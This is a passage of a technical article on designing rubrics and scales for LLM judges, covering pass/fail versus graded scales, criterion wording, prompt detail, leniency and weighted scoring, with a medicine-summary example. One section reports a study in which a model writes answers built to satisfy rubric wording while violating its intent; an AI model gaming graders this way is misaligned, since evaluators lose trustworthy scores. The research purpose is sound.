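Most of the score changes were small, and the median judge gave the same score under both wordings for 76% of the summaries. If each wording adds its own random one-level errors, that level of agreement implies errors in about 12% of the scores. This is far below the 44% error rate at which pass/fail would need fewer texts than the evenly spaced five-level scale.

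A stable score can still be wrong. The researchers compared the judges' ratings with the rounded average of three experts' ratings. Only six of the 25 judges matched that average for at least 40% of the summaries. A judge that always answered 4 would have matched it for about 35%.

### Measures that allow a fair comparison

Agreement can look better or worse on a shorter scale even when the graders are equally good. Suppose two graders' impressions of the same texts are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.8. The graders report them either on the evenly spaced five-level scale or as pass/fail with the pass mark at the median.

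| Measure of agreement | Five levels | Pass/fail |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 54% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Within one level | 97% | 100% |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as much as one between 1 and 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, so on a five-level scale a one-level difference counts one-sixteenth as much as a four-level difference.

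The graders' impressions are identical in both columns, but exact agreement and plain kappa are higher for pass/fail, while weighted kappa is higher for five levels. Comparing these figures across scales of different lengths can therefore be misleading. On CHARM-100, naturalness, an ordered criterion, had a weighted kappa of 0.72 and factual accuracy had a plain kappa of 0.64, but Rao and Callison-Burch point out that the two figures are not comparable.

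A fairer test is to have the judge score the same texts in both formats, using separate requests, and check both sets of results against the same outcome. If the pharmacy wants to know which summaries to reject, people can label a sample as acceptable or unacceptable. The pharmacy can then use half of the sample to choose the best pass mark on the longer scale and the other half to compare the two formats' sensitivity and specificity.

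If the pharmacy instead wants to rank summaries, it can compare the formats by how often an acceptable summary scores higher than an unacceptable one, counting ties as half. For pass/fail verdicts, this figure equals balanced accuracy. To track average quality, the pharmacy can compare how many texts each format needs to detect a difference that people have already confirmed.

Merging the levels of an existing scale takes less work than collecting new pass/fail judgments, and it shows how much of the disagreement was between neighboring scores. But the merged results may differ from direct pass/fail judgments, because a judge asked for pass or fail might use a different pass mark.

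### What happens to the middle scores

Husain's worry about middle scores seems to apply less to model judges than to people. Some models avoid the ends of a scale, as GPT-5 did with the clock drawings, but many give scores clustered near the top. On CHARM-100, Gemini tended toward the extremes.

A middle score can also carry useful information, as Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) show in *AgentJudgeBench*. They tested six judges on models' plans for using software tools, which involved choosing the right tools, filling in their inputs and ordering the steps. Each judge scored the plans 0, 0.5 or 1 on four qualities, and a program calculated the reference scores. Each judge gave a 0.5 in between 12% and 28% of its verdicts.

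Converting the verdicts to pass/fail raised each judge's agreement with the reference by 7 to 13 points. The new ranking of judges had almost no correlation with the old one (0.03), and GPT-OSS-20B rose from fifth place to first.

This improvement is artificial because the researchers turned a half mark into a pass when the reference score was at least 0.5 and into a fail otherwise, so every half mark counted as correct. The judges that gave the most half marks gained the most. GPT-OSS-20B gave them in 26.5% of verdicts and gained 13.0 points, while QwQ-32B gave them in 15.2% and gained 7.1. Without the reference score, a real pass/fail judge would get some of these cases wrong. Verma and colleagues recommend keeping the three levels because they found that half marks reflect real uncertainty.

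Their counts for QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, the two judges that agreed most, show the results of a rule that does not use the reference score.

| Treatment of half marks | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Keep three levels | 88% | 0.61 |
| Count as fail | 90% | 0.67 |
| Count as pass | 97% | 0.47 |

Counting half marks as passes gives the highest raw agreement but the lowest kappa. Nearly every verdict is then a pass, so two judges would agree most of the time by chance. For the two judges that agreed least, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B, counting half marks as passes raised raw agreement from 70% to 97% but barely changed kappa.

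A pass/fail scale has no middle score, so the judge has to pass or fail even the texts it is uncertain about, and a lenient judge will pass most of them. If the uncertainty comes from missing information, a "cannot assess" verdict is more informative than a middle score or a forced pass.

### Longer scales and different number ranges

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* that people and model judges agreed slightly better on a 0–5 scale than on longer ones. Twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The researchers compared the students' average scores with the models' using the intraclass correlation, which falls when two sets of scores differ in overall level or rank the items differently.

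| Benchmark | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

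The best scale varied by benchmark, but each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so small differences may be due to chance. Differences between benchmarks were much larger than differences between scales. The students agreed with one another slightly less on the 0–10 scale than on the other two, which may explain part of the dip on 0–10.

This study provides little evidence about pass/fail, which it did not test. It also allowed fractions on every scale, so a grader could give 3.7 out of 5, which is as precise as 74 out of 100. The study therefore compared scales with different ranges, but did not test how the number of available levels affects scores.

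*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider set of ranges. GPT-5-mini answered 2,284 questions and tasks from six benchmarks, then graded the same answers on each of 13 ranges, some ordinary, such as 0–10 and 0–100, and others strange, such as 0.74–1.48. The researchers changed only the range in the prompt and converted all the scores to a 0–100 scale before comparing them.

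On the other ranges, 14.2% of scores differed from those on the 0–5 range by more than 10 points, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. The unusual ranges raised this average. On 0.74–1.48, 24% of scores differed by more than 10 points, compared with about 10% on 0–10 and 0–100. These figures include any differences that would have appeared if GPT-5-mini had graded the same answers again on the same range.

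Changing the range also changed how generous the judge appeared. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chatbot requests, the average score, converted to a 100-point scale, was 97.4 with the 0–5 range but 93.3 with both 0–10 and 0–100. There were no human scores to show which was most accurate. A developer who has measured a judge's offset on one range should therefore measure it again before switching to another.

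The cause seems to be the judge's tendency to give certain numbers. On the 0–5 range, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum score to 78.9% of the answers. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which converts to only 80 out of 100. As a result, 81.5% of the scores on that range differed by more than 10 points from those on a 0–100 scale. On a range from 1.3 to 2.04, GPT-5-mini often gave 2.0, which is close to the maximum, and only 12.1% of the scores differed by that much.

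Telling GPT-5-mini to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer made its scores depend less on the range used. The share of mathematics scores on the 6.2–7.2 range that differed by more than 10 points from the 0–5 scores fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because it is harder to say when a chatbot answer is excellent than when a mathematics answer is correct.

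Kim and colleagues also added two benchmarks to compare tasks that have checkable answers with tasks that need more judgment. On average, 11.8% of scores moved by more than 10 points on mathematics, science and coding, compared with 19.9% on writing, chatbot requests and following instructions. Arena-Hard, in the second group, was an exception at 9.9%.

Some judges adapted to an unusual range much better than others. When the range changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 on science and mathematics questions, 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 12.7% of GPT-5.4's and 99.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's. A familiar range with a round maximum avoids most of this risk, especially if the prompt explains what earns the top score.

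### Matching the format to the criterion

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend choosing the format separately for each criterion. Pass/fail suits a requirement with a defensible threshold, and ordered levels suit a quality that varies by degree. A scale should have few enough levels that someone can describe each one. Three to five well-used levels keep most of the information, and on a 100-point scale it is hard to explain how a 73 differs from a 74.

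| Situation | Suggested format | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement has a defensible threshold, such as the correct dose | Pass/fail | A middle score would have no clear meaning |
| A quality has real gradations, such as how plain the language is | Three to five described levels | A single pass mark would hide differences that readers notice |
| A text should contain several separate facts | One pass/fail check per fact | The total shows progress, and each verdict shows what is missing |
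| The developer needs the share of acceptable texts | Pass/fail | The verdicts measure that share directly |
| The developer wants to detect a small change in average quality | Three to five described levels | Pass/fail needs more texts if the judge makes good use of the levels |
| Nearly every text gets the same verdict | A few described levels, or a pass mark closer to the middle | The verdicts contain little information about average quality |
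| The judge gives most texts the same score on a longer scale | Clearer level descriptions, or pass/fail | The extra levels add little if the judge rarely uses them |
| The developer has to rank many similar texts | A longer scale | Pass/fail leaves most of the texts tied |

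## Writing criteria precise enough to apply

A judge told to rate "helpfulness" without a definition may score something other than what the developer meant. Developers can narrow the meaning by naming a specific requirement, describing what earns each score or verdict, and adding worked examples, which are sample texts with their correct grades. Longer prompts often add all three at once, which makes it hard to tell which one changed the scores.

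### Rewriting "rate helpfulness from 1 to 5"

Suppose the pharmacy's first prompt says only "Rate the helpfulness of this summary from 1 to 5." Patients will read the summary to learn how to take the tablet and whether they should avoid it. The pharmacy could describe the levels like this:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 5 | The dose is correct, the summary says that people with a stomach ulcer must not take the tablet, and all the language is plain |
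| 4 | The dose and the ulcer warning are correct, but there is one unexplained medical term |
| 3 | The dose and the ulcer warning are correct, but there are several unexplained medical terms |
| 2 | The dose is correct, but the ulcer warning is missing or vague |
| 1 | The dose is wrong or missing |

The summary from the earlier example now gets a 2, because it gives the correct dose but only tells patients to speak to their doctor about "other health problems". Under the original prompt, a judge could reasonably have given it a 4 for its clear language.

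A score of 1 still doesn't show whether the summary contains the warning, but separate pass/fail checks do. In the examples below, the leaflet's dose is one tablet twice a day.

| Check | Example that passes | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| States how much to take and how often, as in the leaflet | "Take one tablet twice a day" | "Take one tablet when needed" |
| Says that people with a stomach ulcer must not take the tablet | "Do not take this if you have a stomach ulcer" | "Speak to your doctor if you have other health problems" |
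| Explains every medical term in everyday words | "Anticoagulants (medicines that thin the blood)" | "Avoid concurrent anticoagulants" |

### Criteria for one text or for many

The ulcer check is precise, but it works for only one leaflet. A reusable check could require the summary to name "every group of people who must not take the medicine". The judge would then have to find those groups in each leaflet. A broader check, such as "covers safety", would fit any leaflet but might pass almost any summary.

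Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, tested how much the specificity of criteria matters. Judges from the Qwen family had to tell good answers from bad ones on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations. They used either no criteria, five general qualities such as accuracy and completeness, 37 criteria shared by many questions, or criteria physicians had written for the individual question. The judges preferred the good answer most reliably with the question-specific criteria. Broader criteria produced many ties because both answers often passed.

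However, the test favored specific criteria. Physicians had written the good answers, while a language model wrote the bad ones by following criteria for unrelated questions, so the bad answers were likely to miss the details that a question-specific criterion checks. Two answers that both address the question would be harder to tell apart.

Writing criteria for every question takes a lot of expert time, so Dhole and Agichtein also had a language model write them. With only the question as input, the model wrote criteria whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with those from the physicians' criteria. Adding the physicians' criteria for 20 similar questions to the input raised the correlation to 0.55. That is still moderate, so an expert should review such criteria before a judge uses them.

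### Describing levels and adding examples

A developer may not need to describe every level of a scale. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had two models score answers from 1 to 5. Removing the rubric lowered GPT-4o's correlation with human scores from 0.67 to 0.59, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.64 to 0.56. But describing only the scores of 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five, as long as the prompt still specified which quality to grade. The pharmacy would still need to describe the 2, because descriptions of 1 and 5 alone wouldn't show that a missing warning limits the score to 2.

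Yoshida (2025) got a similar result with essays in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*. Three of four models scored about as accurately with a simplified rubric as with a detailed one, and the fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did worse with more detail.

The value of examples also depends on the judge. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) started with an essay rubric with 10 to 18 sample essays. On one set of argumentative essays, cutting the samples to three lowered GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores from 0.44 to 0.39 but hardly changed Llama 3.1 70B's. The researchers then took rubrics that covered separate qualities and had no samples, and added three samples and more context. GPT-4o's correlation for the quality of ideas rose from 0.47 to 0.55. Llama's correlation for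 ideas stayed at 0.55, and its correlations for organization, word choice and sentence fluency fell slightly.

The three samples had high, medium and low scores. Covering the range is sensible because some judges, when shown only one example, give scores close to that example's score. These correlations don't measure leniency.

### Longer prompts and leniency

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also measured the direction of judges' errors. They gave ten recent models prompts at three levels of detail. The base prompt contained little more than the task and the scale. The short prompt added clearer instructions and three or four examples. The long prompt had detailed rules, a step-by-step procedure and more examples. For rating tasks, it also described every level of the scale.

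In the pass/fail task, the judges had the correct answers. Leniency, here meaning the share of errors that were false passes, was 28.9 percentage points lower with the long prompt than with the base prompt, while accuracy hardly changed. The table shows the number of errors of each kind, calculated from the published rates, with 12,000 verdicts per row.

| Prompt | False passes | False fails | All errors | Accuracy | Leniency |
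|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 330 | 76 | 406 | 96.6% | 81.3% |
| Short | 283 | 103 | 386 | 96.8% | 73.3% |
| Long | 249 | 226 | 475 | 96.0% | 52.4% |

The long prompt prevented 81 false passes but added 150 false fails. If the number of false fails had stayed at 76, leniency would have fallen only to about 77%, so most of the drop came from the added false fails. The short prompt prevented fewer false passes but produced the fewest errors overall.

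The effect varied by model. DeepSeek V4 Pro's false fails rose from 4 to 54 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 9 to 56, but neither passed fewer wrong answers. GPT-5.5 benefited more. Its false passes fell from 31 to 18, while its total errors stayed about the same.

The long prompt may also have changed the standard, because it included an instruction to fail an answer with a critical error in its reasoning, even if the final result looked plausible. For about 125 of the 150 added false fails, the correct label was the judges' own majority verdict, so a judge that found a real flaw in the reasoning would have counted as wrong if most of the others had missed it.

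Changing the model shifted leniency by an average of 23.2 points, compared with 18.1 for changing the prompt. Across all prompts, leniency ranged from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favored the answers because another Gemini model wrote them. Reducing the amount of reasoning made little difference.

The same ten models also rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity, on scales of 1–7, −3 to 3, 0–1 and 0–100. Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted the scores to the 1–7 scale and compared them with human ratings, averaged over 10 people per sentence for sentiment and 15 for toxicity. More detail made almost no difference to the sentiment ratings. For toxicity, the average offset, ignoring direction, fell from 0.21 to 0.12 points, and the average error per sentence fell from 0.68 to 0.50.

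Much of the improvement in the toxicity offset came from the −3 to 3 scale. On the other three scales, the offset fell only from 0.14 to 0.11. A harmless sentence should get a −3 on the −3 to 3 scale, but the judges may have taken 0 to mean "neutral", and they overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points. The longer prompts made the scale clearer. The added examples also had scores based on human ratings, which showed the judges how people had used the scale.

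Scores on the 0–1 and 0–100 scales were slightly closer to the human ratings, with an average error of 0.44 points compared with 0.55 on the two coarser scales. Rounding explains some of this difference. The human averages contained fractions, so even a perfect judge limited to whole numbers from 1 to 7 would be off by about a quarter of a point.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompt detail because adding detail changed accuracy so little. That advice suits tasks like theirs, where the judge has the correct answer or the quality being judged has a familiar meaning. It suits the pharmacy less well, because its judge can't apply the rule that a missing ulcer warning is unacceptable unless the prompt includes it.

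### Criteria that people apply differently

Some criteria are hard for a judge to apply because people disagree about them too. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) asked three language models and 12 people with a background in software engineering to judge 24 explanations of why a program had failed, with a pass/fail verdict on each of four criteria.

| Criterion | People passed | Judges passed (average) | Judges agreed with people |
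|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91% | 93% | 86% |
| Explains the causes clearly | 78% | 93% | 74% |
| Gives useful next steps | 90% | 96% | 88% |
| Is brief | 58% | 90% | 58% |

The judges were far more lenient than people on brevity, and their verdicts were almost unrelated to people's. The published rates imply that the judges passed about 91% of the cases a person had passed and 89% of the cases a person had failed.

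On the other three criteria, people failed too few explanations for the study to show whether the judges would catch bad ones, although Porbeck and colleagues conclude that the judges are a reliable substitute for people. A judge that passed every explanation would have agreed with people 91% of the time about whether the explanation identified the problem, more often than the real judges did. It would also have agreed with people more often than the real judges did about the causes and the next steps.

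The human raters did not all agree on the brevity of any of the 24 explanations, and they found brevity the hardest criterion to apply. The study is small, and one model wrote all the explanations. Even so, a more detailed prompt could not make a judge match a standard that people don't share. A word limit would remove the disagreement about length, but someone would have to choose the limit, and a short text can still waste words.

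### Checklists that leave the score to the judge

Breaking a vague quality into smaller checks doesn't always make a judge's overall score more accurate. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested eight judges with checklists that GPT-4o had generated in six ways, for 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. Each judge answered the items with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and then chose the overall result itself.

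They also tried using a checklist only when a judge's repeated verdicts on the same text differed. This selective use brought a significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations when judges picked the better of two answers, but no significant improvement when they scored single answers from 1 to 5.

Checklists were more useful overall for comparing pairs than for giving 1–5 scores. Six of the eight judges were least accurate at comparing pairs when they had no checklist. On the 1–5 scores, half of the judges agreed least with people when they used the basic checklist. More specific items worked best for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B but worst for Gemma 2 9B.

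Inconsistency in the human scores may explain part of the difference. People agreed more than 90% of the time about which of two answers was better, but the experts' 1–5 scores correlated with one another at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones. A checklist may make a judge more accurate without bringing its scores closer to the experts' scores.

Furuhashi and colleagues also examined 102 checklist items that had made a small judge model agree less with people. More than 85% were usable, and 77% of the usable ones overlapped with criteria people had written. Lower agreement with an overall human score is therefore not enough reason to delete a sensible check. The study did not test scores that a program calculates from checklist answers.

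### Meeting the wording but not the intent

A clear criterion can still test for the wrong thing. Suppose the pharmacy's dose check is "The summary contains no false statement about the dose." A summary that never mentions the dose would pass. The judge has applied the criterion as written, but patients don't know how many tablets to take, and the pharmacy counts too few failures. The pharmacy can fix this by also requiring the summary to state the dose.

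A check can also record that something is present without testing whether it is any good. The criterion "Mentions stomach ulcers" would pass a summary with the dangerous sentence "This tablet is safe for people with stomach ulcers." Porbeck and colleagues used a program to check whether an explanation drew on the code, and it passed any explanation with at least two references to lines or functions, even irrelevant ones. The criteria about the problem, its causes and the next steps were better predictors than this check of whether a model could then repair the code.

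Criteria about what to avoid need particular care. HealthBench's criteria carry positive or negative points, and an answer receives the points for every criterion it meets. In Dhole and Agichtein's study, a model wrote ten criteria for a question from someone in labor at a rural health post, without seeing any examples. One was "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", worth −5 points. A safe answer meets this criterion, so it loses five points. All five negative criteria have the same fault, so an answer that met all ten would score zero. Similar mistakes may help explain why the criteria written without examples gave an average score of −0.04, compared with 0.37 for the physicians' criteria.

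*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) describes how a judge might reward an answer that invents a 60-day return period when a shop allows only 30 days. If the rubric's criterion is a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer, the judge has no instruction to check the shop's policy.

They also looked for such gaps by trying to exploit criteria. One model wrote answers meant to score highly on a criterion while violating its intent, a second scored them, and a third decided whether the high-scoring answers violated the intent. On 20 criteria drawn from human preferences, 46.4% of attempts succeeded. After revisions such as stating what the judge must not reward, the rate fell to 36.0%, while agreement among judges hardly changed. Judges can therefore agree closely on a criterion that is still easy to exploit.

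More specific wording was not always safer. Attacks succeeded only 30% and 33% of the time against two less specific sets of criteria, and Roy and colleagues suggest that precise criteria give the attacking model a clearer target. These rates don't predict errors on ordinary texts, whose writers aren't trying to exploit the criteria. They are also approximate, since human reviewers confirmed only 73% of the violations the third model reported.

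### Testing a criterion with two people

Before using a criterion, the pharmacy can check it against five properties that Roy and colleagues list: it covers one behavior, has no contradictory conditions, concerns something the judge can see, is concrete enough to apply, and makes clear when it applies. "Names the warning in plain language" covers two behaviors, naming the warning and using plain language. "Helps patients take the tablet safely" depends on what patients do later, which the judge can't see.

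Two people should then apply the criterion separately to the same texts. At least one of them should not have helped write it, because its authors may rely on conventions they never wrote down.

Suppose two pharmacists check 50 summaries for the ulcer warning and disagree about eight. In three cases, one of them missed a sentence. In the other five, the summary says "Ask your doctor first if you have stomach problems," which only one pharmacist accepted. The pharmacy has to decide whether that sentence is enough. If it isn't, it can be added to the criterion as a failing example. The pharmacists should then test the new wording on different summaries, because they already know the answers for the old ones.

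If a wording problem affects 5% of summaries, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one affected summary. To find rarer problems, the pharmacy can write a few summaries that satisfy the criterion's wording but not its intent. These can also reveal a misreading that both pharmacists share.

The same test would have exposed the problem with brevity in the study by Porbeck and colleagues, where two randomly chosen raters would have disagreed at least about 40% of the time. Huynh and colleagues found that judges agreed more with people where people agreed more with one another. This doesn't prove that resolving human disagreements improves a judge, since some texts may be easier for everyone to grade.

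Replacing the two people with language models is cheaper but less useful. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, broke rubrics into small clauses and had five judge models apply them. One of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from about 0.58 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Rewriting the same number of other clauses produced almost none of this gain.

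But the judges' agreement with human experts did not measurably change. On medical conversations and dialogue replies, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the study's criteria. Han and Kim did not test rewrites based on disagreements between people. Their results suggest that judges can help find an unclear clause, but that people need to decide what it should mean.

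## Combining criteria into a result

The same verdicts can produce a good score, a mediocre score or a fail, depending on how the developer combines them. Suppose a summary of the pharmacy's leaflet omits the dose but includes the ulcer warning, uses plain language and stays under 150 words. The table shows four possible results.

| Method | Result | What a pharmacist learns | What a pharmacist can't tell |
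|---|---|---|---|
| The judge gives one score from 1 to 5 | Perhaps 4 | The judge liked the summary overall | Whether the judge noticed the missing dose |
| Share of the four checks passed | 0.75 | One check failed | Which check failed, since a summary that is slightly too long also gets 0.75 |
| Weights of 4 (dose), 3 (warning), 2 (language) and 1 (length) | 0.60 | The summary lost 4 of 10 points | Whether it lacks the dose, or lacks the warning and is too long |
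| The dose is required | Fail | The dose is missing or wrong | Whether the rest is any good |

The last three results are calculated from the same list of verdicts, so if the pharmacy keeps the list, it can calculate any of them later without running the judge again. It can't recover the verdicts from the judge's score of 4.

An overall judgment can also contradict the criteria. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests judges of long research reports, describes a pair in which one report clearly did better on the experts' criteria, but all three judges in its error analysis preferred the other.

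Sums have a different weakness, since success on some criteria can compensate for failure on another. Suppose a second summary gives the correct dose and warning but is too long and full of medical terms. With equal weights it scores 0.50, below the summary with no dose, but with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 it scores 0.70 and ranks above that summary.

### The weighted sum

Most rubrics with weights use some version of this formula:

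$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the text meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. For a graded criterion, $v_i$ can also be between 0 and 1. The denominator contains only the positive weights, so a text that meets every positive criterion and has no faults scores 1.

Negative weights penalize faults, so a dangerous error can score lower than an omission. The pharmacy could add a criterion worth −5 points: "States a dose that differs from the leaflet." A summary that omits the dose still scores 0.60, but one that gives a wrong dose scores $(6-5)/10 = 0.10$.

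In the prompt that Rao and Callison-Burch use, a criterion is "met" if the thing it describes is present, whether that thing is good or bad. A judge that marks criteria as "met" too readily will therefore raise scores on positive criteria and lower them on negative ones.

Penalties can push a score below zero, and rubrics differ in how they handle this. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that summarize clinical evidence, raises any negative score to zero. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a study of research agents, describes a version of the formula that divides by the positive weights and keeps the penalties. Two summaries that score 1.0 and −0.4 average 0.3, or 0.5 if the negative score is first raised to zero. Raising each text's negative score to zero can make results look more generous even if the judge makes no mistakes.

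Criteria that don't apply need a rule too. *EvidenceAgentBench* includes one criterion only when the study's abstract gives a reason for downgrading the evidence. Otherwise, it removes that criterion's points from the denominator. This is safe because whether the criterion applies is determined from the abstract, before the judge sees an answer. Letting the judge decide is riskier. *Autorubric* by default skips any criterion that the judge marks "cannot assess". If a judge gave that verdict on the missing dose, the summary would score $6/6 = 1.0$. Counting the criterion as zero would keep the score at 0.60.

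### Where weights come from

Experts usually set the weights when they write the criteria. Asking them about concrete trade-offs helps, such as whether a missing warning is worse than a summary that is both too long and too technical. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 for those three criteria would penalize the two cases equally.

If people have already marked texts by criterion and overall, a developer can instead estimate the weights those people used. Rao and Callison-Burch did this for 1,240 student answers to four chemistry questions. For each question, they used regression to find the weights that best reproduced the teaching assistants' total marks. On three questions, the weights were close to 1 or 2 points per criterion and explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks.

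On the fourth question, the weights explained only 54%, partly because the assistants had given 13 students full marks without ticking any of the criteria. A poor fit can therefore mean that the graders weren't adding up the rubric.

The number of criteria that cover a quality also affects its weight in the total. If the pharmacy splits plain language into five checks worth one point each, language counts for more than the dose, which is worth four points.

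### Testing whether weights change the ranking

Suppose the pharmacy compares two versions of its summarizer by the share of summaries that pass each check.

| Check | Version A | Version B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 98% | 86% | +12 |
| Warning | 92% | 80% | +12 |
| Plain language | 70% | 90% | −20 |
| Length | 80% | 96% | −16 |
| Equal weights | 85.0% | 88.0% | −3.0 |
| Weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 88.8% | 86.0% | +2.8 |

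When every text has the same criteria and all the weights are positive, the gap between two systems is

$$\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B=\frac{\sum_i w_i(a_i-b_i)}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two systems' pass rates on criterion $i$. If A is ahead on every criterion, no choice of positive weights can put B in front. Here the differences have mixed signs, so the weights decide. With the other three weights fixed at 1, the versions tie when the dose has a weight of 2, and A leads if the dose counts for more.

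The pharmacy can run this test on its existing verdicts, using equal weights and the weights that different pharmacists propose. If the order changes, the ranking depends on how important someone considers each check, and the pass rates for each check are more useful than the totals.

The scores on individual criteria also show where a gap between totals comes from. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) examined scores that three Korean language students gave to six school students' essays and 24 model-written ones, using 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The model-written essays averaged 71.8 points and the school students' essays 53.4. The criteria for spelling conventions and suitable register accounted for 8.2 points of the 18.4-point gap. The model-written essays received full marks for spelling conventions in all 72 ratings.

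The school students' essays scored higher on average than every model's essays on creative content and natural phrasing, although the readers agreed poorly on both. The model-written essays still came out ahead overall under the other weightings that Park and Han tried. The ranking is stable for this small sample, but it doesn't mean that the models wrote better in every respect.

### HealthBench's points and its grader

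HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, uses the weighted sum to score answers in 5,000 realistic health conversations. OpenAI developed it with help from 262 physicians from 60 countries. Each conversation has its own criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of these criteria. An answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

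Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the benchmark, illustrates the scoring with the example of a woman who is afraid of starting insulin. An answer can earn 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for telling her to consult a professional about the dose. It loses 8 points for invented clinical information and 2 for an overly complex explanation. An answer that earns all 22 positive points but invents clinical information would score $14/22$, or 0.64. An answer whose only fault is ignoring her fear of needles would score $16/22$, or 0.73.

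Agnoli and colleagues used these criteria to grade the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained such a claim. Readers can't infer that rate from the total, because an overview can also lose points by leaving things out.

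OpenAI checked its grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians' verdicts on whether answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the data contain 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases. At least two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709. In a sample of 3,000 cases, Agnoli and colleagues found 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians compared with one another. The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them that often but have a macro F1 of only 0.44. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses macro F1 for this reason. Macro F1 still doesn't show whether the grader is lenient or severe.

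The check is narrower than the benchmark. It covers 34 criteria that many conversations share, while 85% of the criteria that Agnoli and colleagues applied were specific to one conversation. Agreeing with physicians as often as they agree with each other is also a modest standard, because physicians often disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Most of the variation was specific to the case, and disagreement was more common when a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording. Choosing stricter or more lenient physicians would therefore remove little of the disagreement.

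*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets a formal standard for accepting a grader. Three senior physicians judged answers to 159 items, and the grader was acceptable if its macro F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. The second condition is flawed because a smaller sample widens the interval, which makes it easier for a weak grader to pass.

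Changing the judge can also make scores hard to compare with published ones. Inspect Evals uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge by default. On 250 conversations from the set with the shared criteria, OpenAI's o1 had an error rate of 20%, compared with 8% in the original paper. On 250 difficult conversations, o1 scored 0.18, compared with 0.08 in the paper. The new setup was harsher on the first set and more generous on the second, although the smaller samples may explain part of the difference.

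### One ranking, two judges

*ResearcherBench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests deep research systems on 65 open questions about AI. For each question, one experienced researcher drafted criteria and weights, and a second reviewed them. The 931 criteria have weights of 1 for useful details, 2 for supporting points and 3 for core findings. A report's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets, with no penalties.

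With OpenAI's o3-mini as judge, OpenAI Deep Research came first with 0.703, just ahead of Gemini Deep Research with 0.693. Xu and colleagues had chosen the judge by comparing five models with human experts on ten reports. Both o3-mini and GPT-4.1 had an importance-weighted F1 of 0.80, but the published rates imply that o3-mini passed about 11% less than the experts did, and GPT-4.1 about 13% more.

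Rao and Callison-Burch later graded three of the systems again with two other judges.

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
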